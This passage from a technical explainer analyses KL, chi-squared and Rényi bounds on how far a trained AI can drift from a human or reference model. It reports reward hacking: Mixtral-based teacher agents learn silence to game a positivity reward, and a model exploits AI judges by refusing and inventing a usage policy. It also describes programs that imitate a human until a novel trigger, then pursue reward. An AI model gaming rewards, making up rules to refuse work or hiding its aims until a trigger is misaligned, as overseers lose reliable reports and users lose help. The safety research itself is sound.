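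The unknown p appears on both sides. A smaller p allows more deferral within A and therefore a larger ratio, so the inequality gives no fixed cap on p/q. Solving it for p gives Theorem 5. For extremely small q the result is roughly

p ≤ t² · s / (ln(1/q))³.

The limit therefore goes to zero as q does, but only as a power of the logarithm. It falls faster than the limit under a KL budget, which is proportional to 1/ln(1/q), but the constant s is enormous.

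Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence from imitator to human over the first t steps, again given that the true human stays in the top set:

K ≤ s^(1/3) · t^(2/3) / (1 − β/w)² − ln(1 − β/w).

The average per step goes to zero, but the bound on the total, which is what matters for a long task, keeps growing. The paper's lead author confirmed on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that no amount of data makes this bound approach zero (michaelcohen, 2021, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*).

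### The size of the constants

In a small problem with two actions, a prior weight of w = 0.01 for the true human and β = 10⁻⁴, s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ and its cube root is about 169,000. Even for a single step, Theorem 5 gives a limit below 1 only if q is less than e^(−169,000), or about 10^(−73,000). A limit of one in a thousand would require ln(1/q) to be about ten times as large. Theorem 4 is no more useful here, since its bound after one step is about 172,000 nats.

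The argument behind the theorem gives a much better limit for short runs. Since θ is never above 1, each step can at most double the ratio, and therefore

p ≤ 2^t · q

while the true human is in the top set. With q = 10⁻⁹, this is 2 × 10⁻⁹ after one step, about one in a million after ten and one in a thousand after twenty. At thirty steps it passes 1 and no longer limits anything.

The bound in Theorem 5 grows more slowly with the length of the task, so it must eventually become tighter than the doubling bound. With these constants, that requires more than 10¹⁶ steps and an event whose probability under the human is below about e^(−10¹⁶). The doubling bound is therefore better for any event that could matter in practice. Theorem 5 is mainly useful for showing that the exponent need not grow in proportion to t.

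The actual amount of deferral is more useful than either bound. In the travel agency, the θs add up to about 487 over a whole run. The product of the factors 1 + θ is then between 2⁴⁸⁷ and e⁴⁸⁷, so it places no practical limit on the probability of an event that could happen at any time in the run. But if most of the deferral comes early, during a long period when the human does most of the work, a later stretch may be well protected. If the θs over the next thousand steps cannot add up to more than 0.1, whatever happens in those steps, then no event in that stretch is more than 1.105 times as likely as it would be with the human in charge.

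### Can the ratio stay close to 1?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* whether the probability of catastrophe could stay within a factor of 1 + ε of the human's. He expected the number of questions to the human to grow at least as fast as 1/ε. The lead author thought such a bound was achievable but had not proved one. He was about 75% confident that the existing bound was weak because of the proof technique and that the algorithm was better than the bound suggests.

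A small change to the design would give a bound of this form. The system could keep a running product of the factors 1 + θ, and leave a step entirely to the human whenever its own participation would push the product above a chosen limit c. A step that the human always takes has a ratio of exactly 1, so the ratio for the whole lifetime never exceeds c. Theorem 2 still applies, because its proof doesn't depend on when the system defers. Including the chance that the true human leaves the top set, this gives

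p ≤ c · q + β/w.

Setting a limit c makes more work for the human. If θ were 0.1% at every step, a limit of c = 2 would let the imitator take part in only 693 steps. After that, the human would have to make every decision on which the top candidates disagreed at all. But the human's extra actions would help the system learn faster, so θ might fall in the meantime.

### The additive term

The term β/w appears in any bound that covers all lifetimes, because the results above don't limit p once the true human has left the top set. In the small problem, this term is 1%. Even if the human never causes A, the guarantee allows the imitator to cause A with probability up to 1%, unless the human always acts the same way in the same situation.

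This 1% covers the system's whole lifetime, so it is stricter than a total variation of 0.01 on each use. With the per-use bound, a system with a billion independent uses could be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, whereas here the chance that the protection ever fails is at most 1%. If it does fail, however, many catastrophes may follow, because the same mistaken candidates may go on controlling the system. The expected number in a billion uses could still reach ten million, all of them in the 1% of lifetimes in which the protection fails.

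If the human would cause a catastrophe in only one lifetime in a billion, β/w needs to be about 10⁻⁹. Lowering β achieves this but has a drawback, which the next table shows for the same two actions and w = 0.01.

| β | Chance of losing the true human | Bound s on Σθ³ | Largest possible top set | ln(1/q) at which Theorem 5 begins to limit one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁵ |
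| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 × 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁹ | 4.8 × 10³⁶ | 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹² |

Making the additive term ten million times smaller raises the bound on deferral by a factor of 10²¹. The imitator may also have to consider far more candidates before each action.

Koen Holtman, another participant in the discussion, constructed an example of what happens when β is too high. Suppose 10¹⁰ candidates have equal weights and predict the same actions until one critical moment, when all except the true human predict the same catastrophic action. With β = 10⁻⁴, the top set has room for only 10,000 candidates, so the true human has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If it is left out, the candidates in the set all agree, and the imitator takes the catastrophic action without deferring. With β = 10⁻¹¹, all the candidates fit, the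 true human's prediction lowers the minimum to zero, and the imitator defers.

### Realisability

Theorem 2 requires the true human to be one of the candidates, an assumption statisticians call realisability. In principle the set of candidates can be very broad. It could contain every program that computes a way of acting in linear time, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. The lead author points out that an imitator doesn't face the problem of modelling a world that contains itself, because it can be larger than the human it models.

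A broad set of models makes w extremely small. If β is a hundredth of w, the bound s grows in proportion to 1/w⁴, so each extra bit needed to describe the human multiplies the bound by 16. Christiano suggested that the prior weight of a correct model of a person is probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. Nobody can calculate w for a real human, so developers have to guess it when they set β. Cohen and colleagues name this guesswork and the assumption of realisability as the main weaknesses of their results.

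One proposal is to let the human act for a while first and treat the resulting weights as the new prior. If half of the weight is on candidate models that wrongly predict the next action, one observation nearly doubles the weight of the true model. Candidates that make ordinary mistakes therefore lose weight quickly, and the difficult ones are those that match the human until some later moment.

Christiano described a case in which no method can avoid asking about 1/w questions. There are N candidates and N decisions. At one unknown decision, all the wrong candidates recommend the same catastrophe. At each other decision, a single wrong candidate disagrees with the rest and labels the correct action catastrophic. A candidate that disagrees with all the others may therefore be the only correct one, so the system has to ask every time. The lead author agreed that his algorithm could do no better,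 but thought the case unrealistic.

Vanessa Kosoy, who had developed a similar method, proposed a way to ask fewer questions when there are two actions and every candidate makes definite predictions. The method assumes that dangerous candidates have a total prior weight of at most m. Among the candidates that still fit the evidence, if those predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than m, or if none predicts the other, the system takes that action. Otherwise it asks the human. The dangerous candidates don't have enough weight to create such a lead for an action that no safe candidate predicts. At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight, and later each eliminates at least one candidate, so the number of questions is of order ln(1/m) + m/w.

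Christiano accepted this for humans who act predictably, but expected something closer to (m/w)² for humans who act partly at random. Whether either figure is practical depends on m/w. He thought a correct model could easily take 100 more bits to describe than a dangerous one, which would make m/w about 10³⁰. The lead author expected the opposite, though neither offered a proof. He guessed that the honest candidate would be simpler, because a candidate that imitates the human until it can do harm has to compute both what the human would do and when to stop imitating. Christiano replied that a component of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since the shortest description of a person may be a program that generates the model.

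If no candidate is exactly right, the posterior favours whichever predicts everyday behaviour best. Suppose two candidates start with equal weight, and the one that is wrong about A predicts the human's ordinary choices better by 0.001 nats per action on average. After 10,000 human actions, its weight is typically about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the other's. With β = 10⁻⁴, the candidate that was right about A is no longer in the top set. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator inherits the safety of the best approximation in its set, but leave this to later research.

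### Fairness

The limit on the likelihood ratio of a whole lifetime also requires fairness, the condition from the first section that the environment responds to the imitator and the human in the same way. Here the human's choices must not depend on who took the earlier actions either. Theorems 4 and 5 need this condition, but Theorems 1 and 2 hold without it.

Deferral can make the condition on the human harder to meet. A clerk who sees only the few files that the imitator passes on may decide differently from one who handles every file and knows each case's history, because the first clerk may be bored, hurried or suspicious and may lack that history. The true human in the theorems is whoever answers the imitator's questions, so q would have to describe a person working under those circumstances.

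Kosoy objected that a user's action and the same action by a computer are physically different events, and that a malicious candidate might exploit the difference. She also noted that the method limits only the imitator's outputs, whereas a candidate might do harm through the physical side effects of being run. The lead author agreed that this was worth noting.

Deferring also has to be safe. In a fast-moving situation, the human may answer too late. Christiano asked whether many such systems might all stop to wait at the same time.

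### Use as a reference model

Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the same minimum probabilities as the reference in KL-regularised reinforcement learning. As long as the true human is in the top set, this prevents the system from inheriting the errors of an ordinary reference model.

The proof takes one line. Write M(x) for the minimum probability of a course of action x, multiplied over its steps, and P(x) for the system's probability. Since M(x) is never larger than Q(x), the log ratio ln(P(x)/M(x)) is never smaller than ln(P(x)/Q(x)). Averaging both over what the system does gives

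KL(P‖M) ≥ KL(P‖Q).

If a system's divergence from this reference is within a given bound, its divergence from the human is therefore within the same bound. Cohen and colleagues summarise the resulting rule as "Don't do anything I might never do".

The minimums add up to less than one, so no system that always acts can match them. At any step, the smallest possible divergence from them is −ln(1 − θ). For the clerk in the table, this is 0.15 nats, so even a perfect copy of the human would exceed a budget of 0.01. With θ at 1% throughout, a thousand steps would require at least 10 nats. If the candidates disagree so completely that every minimum is zero, the divergence is infinite whatever the system does. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the system decline to act, ideally handing the decision to a human. Giving unfinished tasks a reward of zero would encourage the system to act whenever its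 budget allows.

This removes the error in the reference but keeps the limitations of a KL bound. Selecting among samples would give a multiplicative guarantee with the same reference. Suppose that, for a single decision, a system draws n candidate actions from the minimum probabilities, chooses one of the actions it has drawn, and defers to the human if every draw comes up empty. The draws include a catastrophic action with probability at most n·q, and the human adds at most q, so

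p ≤ (n + 1) · q.

This cap is relative to the human, unlike those in the previous section. It holds while the true human is in the top set, so the additive term β/w remains.

### Approximating the top set

In October 2024, Cohen and colleagues described the imitator as intractable and said that how to approximate it in practice was an open question. Exact Bayesian updating over any rich set of candidates is far beyond what a computer can do, and each action requires taking a minimum over up to 1/β candidates. They therefore ran no experiments with the imitator as a reference model. They knew of no state-of-the-art language model trained this way, and hoped their work would motivate a major industry effort to produce one.

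An obvious substitute is a group of separately trained neural networks that defers when its members disagree. In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy suggested training a population of networks and checking how well they agree. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, answered that networks from the same training process probably behave very similarly, and Vlad Mikulik worried that they would share the same errors. In that case θ would stay close to zero and the system would not defer. The lead author accepted this and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. The 2024 paper calls an ensemble a possible step forward, but expresses reluctance to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities.

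## What an optimiser can do within each bound

The limits on p in the earlier sections apply to the worst imitator that each bound permits. An imitator that only learns to predict the human may stay far below them. But if the catastrophic event A, or something that leads to A, earns a high reward, an optimiser gains by using all the divergence the bound allows to make A more likely, so training pushes the system towards the worst case.

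Under a limit on total variation, moving a given amount of probability uses the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it. The optimiser therefore does best by taking probability from the lowest-reward actions and giving it all to the highest-reward one. Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this. Any action the optimiser takes more often than its reference model does must be reward-optimal, because otherwise the optimiser could shift some of the extra probability to a better action without increasing the total variation. This holds even if the reference model is a perfect copy of a trustworthy human. If the limit is 0.01 and A is the highest-reward outcome, the optimiser causes A in 1% of uses.

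Developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, equal to the divergence times a weight η. The best policy multiplies the reference's probability of each outcome x by e^(r(x)/η), where r(x) is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference matches the human in the running example, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for everything else. The best policy then multiplies the odds of A by e^(1/η), which makes it the same as the worst-case imitator. When η is about 0.074, the divergence is 0.01 nats and p is 0.00079, the maximum for that divergence.

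Small changes in the weight greatly change how often the optimiser causes A. At η = 0.1 it causes A in about 22 of every million uses, and at η = 0.04 it causes A in 98.6% of uses. Cohen and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried a fixed penalty per token. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They switched to a fixed budget for each conversation instead.

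### The price of certainty

An optimiser can make A certain by conditioning the reference on A, which means keeping only the behaviour that causes A. This gives the first section's imitator that always causes A, whose KL divergence from the reference is exactly ln(1/q) nats. The binary-KL inequality with p = 1 shows that this is the smallest divergence that makes A certain.

With a budget of K nats, an optimiser can therefore make certain any event whose probability under the reference is at least e^(−K). This threshold is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for 10 nats and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for 20 nats. Spread over a conversation of 256 tokens, these budgets look small, at about 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token.

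The event can also be a long pattern of behaviour. Suppose the reference model starts some pattern in one conversation out of 22,000 and, once it has started, nearly always continues. Making the pattern certain takes 10 nats of divergence, almost all of it in the first few steps. After that, the reference is already very likely to continue, so the rest of the pattern adds almost no divergence, however long the conversation lasts.

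### Harm without an upper limit

Expected harm can be large even when p is small if the harm has no upper limit. Suppose that for every size c, the human has probability c⁻² of causing an event with harm c. The human's expected harm from such an event is c · c⁻² = 1/c, so larger events contribute less.

Now consider a system that usually copies the human but, with probability w, causes one of these events in the way the human would. Making the event certain would cost ln(c²) = 2 ln c nats. KL divergence is convex, so doing it a fraction w of the time costs at most w · 2 ln c. Setting

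w = K / (2 ln c)

keeps the divergence within K. The expected harm is then at least K · c/(2 ln c), which grows without limit as c increases.

With a chi-squared budget, by contrast, the order-2 bound implies that p is at most q + √(χ²·q). Since √q = 1/c, the expected harm from the event is at most 1/c + √χ². The table uses a budget of 0.01 for both divergences.

| Size of harm c | Human's expected harm | Mixture within the KL budget | Limit under the chi-squared budget |
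|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.101 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 360 | 0.100 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 240,000 | 0.100 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 180 million | 0.100 |

The last column applies to one event at a time. If a system spreads its chi-squared budget over n events of very different sizes, the limit on their total rises to about √(n·χ²), or 1 for a hundred events. With infinitely many sizes there is no limit, because the human's harm then has infinite variance. A bound on the Rényi divergence of any order above 2 would still give a finite limit in this example.

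In general, the stricter the divergence, the less we need to assume about the human. The following conditions, where h is the harm, guarantee that the imitator's expected harm is finite when the divergence budget is finite. The KL condition follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, and the Rényi condition follows from Hölder's inequality.

| Budget | Condition on the harm h that the human causes |
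|---|---|
| Total variation | No possible harm exceeds some fixed size |
| KL from imitator to human | The average of e^(λh) is finite for some λ above 0 |
| Rényi, order α | The average of h^(α/(α−1)) is finite |
| Cap on the likelihood ratio | The average of h is finite |

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The same calculation applies to errors in a reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into the true utility V and an error X. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. If the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail, policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

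The policy in their proof raises the probability of a reward above t to M/t, which adds about M to the average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about M/t times the logarithm of one over the original probability. For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. When errors in the reward cause the heavy tail and true utility is light-tailed, the policy's true utility ends up no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but their theorem only shows that true utility doesn't improve. The policy does actual damage only if the highly rewarded behaviour is also harmful.

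If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty instead raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice. They give an example in which errors occur only when utility lies between −1 and 1, so strong optimisation selects mediocre outputs with large errors.

They also tested two open reward models, which are networks that score text as a human rater would. Rewards for 16,000 texts generated by a chatbot were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, while a test on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence in 1% of replies would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a divergence of 13.35 nats from the chatbot because the chatbot would almost never write that sequence.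 The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so a heavier tail could exist at higher rewards.

Developers can prevent the problem by limiting the reward, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading system with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge losses. Developers can also use a stricter divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a family of heavy tails that fall like e^(−t^θ), with θ below 1. In the paper's experiments, which included deliberately heavy-tailed rewards and token sequences designed to fool the reward model, Rényi divergences of higher order reduced the inflation of extreme rewards more than KL did.

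### Chi-squared penalties

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that KL is too weak to stop a language model from exploiting reward errors, and adds a chi-squared penalty. It shows that, for rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under this penalty makes no output more than about 1 + R/η times as likely as the reference does. Under KL alone, the factor can reach about e^(R/η).

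The difference comes from how much the penalty increases when the optimiser adds a little more probability to an outcome. Under chi-squared this increase grows with the likelihood ratio, whereas under KL it grows only with the ratio's logarithm, so the optimiser stops only when the ratio is exponentially large. The next table shows the running example with a reward of 1 for A, where the chi-squared penalty is η times half the divergence.

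| Penalty weight η | p under the KL penalty | p under the chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.04 | 0.986 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

With a bounded reward, a chi-squared penalty thus gives a multiplicative guarantee, but a chi-squared budget does not. At a penalty weight of 0.05, the optimiser stops at a chi-squared divergence of only 4 × 10⁻⁷, because any further divergence would add more to the penalty than to the reward. A fixed budget of 0.01 would let it continue to a ratio of about 3,200. But the guarantee requires training to find the true optimum, and it is relative to the reference model.

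Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example in which the reference takes a safe action half the time and two rare actions, one good and one bad, with probability 1/(2n) each. There is about a 14% chance that the n training examples, each a pair of responses, contain neither rare action, and the learned reward may then confuse the two. If it does, with n = 1,000 and η = 0.072, the KL-penalised policy takes the bad action about half the time. Under their penalty, the limit on the ratio keeps the probability of the bad action below 1%.

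Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared by another route. They assume that the reward used in training, the proxy, has a correlation of ρ with the true reward when the reference model acts. Measured in standard deviations, the proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at divergence χ² from the reference can raise the average error by at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). It follows that

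gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)] / ρ.

For example, if ρ is 0.9, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least 0.63 standard deviations.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on five tasks in which optimising the proxy alone made the true reward much worse. In the traffic simulation, for instance, the proxy was average speed, and the automated cars learned to block motorway entrances so that traffic already on the motorway moved faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty of each type.

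| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Having a penalty mattered more than the choice of divergence, although chi-squared did clearly better on the last task and worked over a wider range of weights. On all but the chatbot task, the best penalties compared how often the two policies visited each situation, rather than their choices within a situation. In the insulin simulation, slightly lower doses at each step had moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

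These experiments measure average reward, and the theorem is hard to apply to rare catastrophes. If a clerk makes a billion-dollar mistake once in a billion files, the mistake alone gives the true cost per file a standard deviation of about $31,600. Suppose everyday costs have a standard deviation of $100 and a correlation of 0.9 with the proxy, which ignores the mistake. The proxy's correlation with the true cost is about 0.003. A million recorded files would probably not include the mistake, so developers would measure a correlation of 0.9 and use a penalty that is far too weak.

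### Simple behaviour in new situations

So far we have assumed that the reference is as safe as the human. In practice it is usually a learned imitator, and its errors can allow dangerous behaviour with only a small divergence from the reference. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper shows how this happens when the reference is an ideal Bayesian imitator whose candidate models are computer programs, each with a prior weight that halves for every extra bit of length.

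For each candidate model of the human, we can write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues reward. Suppose the extra instructions take Δ bits. The second program then has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, and recordings cannot lower this fraction, because the two make the same predictions about everything recorded. When the event finally happens, such programs hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, which means that

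KL(reward-seeking policy‖imitator) ≤ Δ · ln 2.

This holds even if the human would never act that way. Δ includes the lengths of a planning procedure, a description of the reward, a description of the triggering event, and a number that sets how much reward to aim for. It doesn't depend on the length of the task, or directly on the amount of training data.

More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the description length of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a certain date is one such event, since even a distant date can have a short description. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An optimiser could imitate the reference until such an event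 occurs and save its divergence budget for afterwards.

How serious this is depends on Δ. A budget of 20 nats covers about 29 bits, which is very little for a planning program. A thousand bits would require up to 693 nats, far more than Cohen and colleagues allowed in their experiments. But a budget of 0.01 nats per step reaches that total after 69,300 steps. The imitator in the theorem is also impossible to compute, and the argument applies to neural networks only as far as they share its bias towards simple explanations. If the reference were instead the imitator that defers to the human, this particular weakness would be removed while the true human stays in that imitator's top set.

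### The Mixtral experiment

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model that was then nearly state of the art. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original Mixtral model was both the student and the agent's reference. A separate classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, and this score was the agent's reward.

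The agent's design enforced a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use and mixed its own token scores with the reference's probabilities accordingly. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

Both kinds of agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence was a simple way to collect steady rewards. The agents used most of their budget on the first few empty messages, after which the reference predicted more silence. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more exchanges and so more rewards. The 10-nat agent had too small a budget for this change and was only moderately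 successful at keeping the student silent.

Cohen and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of pairs and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. When they doubled the length of the conversations without increasing the budget, empty replies became more frequent for the 20-nat agent and stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat one. This change halved the average divergence per token, but the behaviour was no closer to the original model's.

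Cohen and colleagues guess that fewer than one in 22,000 human conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to an anxious student, but they didn't measure this. If they are right, a consistently silent agent is more than 10 nats from the human while staying within 10 nats of the model. The experiment also didn't test whether the best-rewarded behaviour is usually simple, since the empty reply happened to be both best-rewarded and simple.

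### Whether training still uses the penalty

In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models had a KL penalty towards a predictive base model. Published training methods now vary. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as a typical part of training on a learned reward model. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in particular languages, sets the penalty's weight to zero.

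One reason to drop the penalty is that it may not improve performance. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model averaged 53.4% on five sets of mathematics problems after standard training with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that the penalty preserved factual accuracy and well-calibrated confidence but limited gains in mathematics. *APO* (2025) found that a model for text and images learned to reason faster without the penalty, but later lost some of this ability and did worse on general tests.

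*CARE-RFT* attributes the limited gains to a penalty that grows without bound as the reference's probability of a token approaches zero. This is compatible with the complaint that KL is too weak. If the model always uses a token with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹, that adds about 20.7 nats to the divergence. The resulting penalty discourages a new line of reasoning whose reward is uncertain, but an exploit that reliably earns a large reward can still outweigh it.

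Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026) left the penalty out by default when they trained models on scores from AI judges. When they tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with judges that score without reasoning first, the models still exploited the judges in much the same way. For a reward between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.1 allows the optimum to make an event about 22,000 times as likely, and a weight of 0.01 allows a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

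Judges that reasoned before scoring were harder to exploit, but one model trained without the penalty still learned to do so by refusing a request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. On a creative-writing benchmark, another AI judge preferred its answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, about 90% of the time.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model change the reward little, because the reward tends to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in training with human feedback, with rule-based mathematics rewards and with AI judges. The method discourages some exploits but does not limit divergence, so it gives no upper bound on p.
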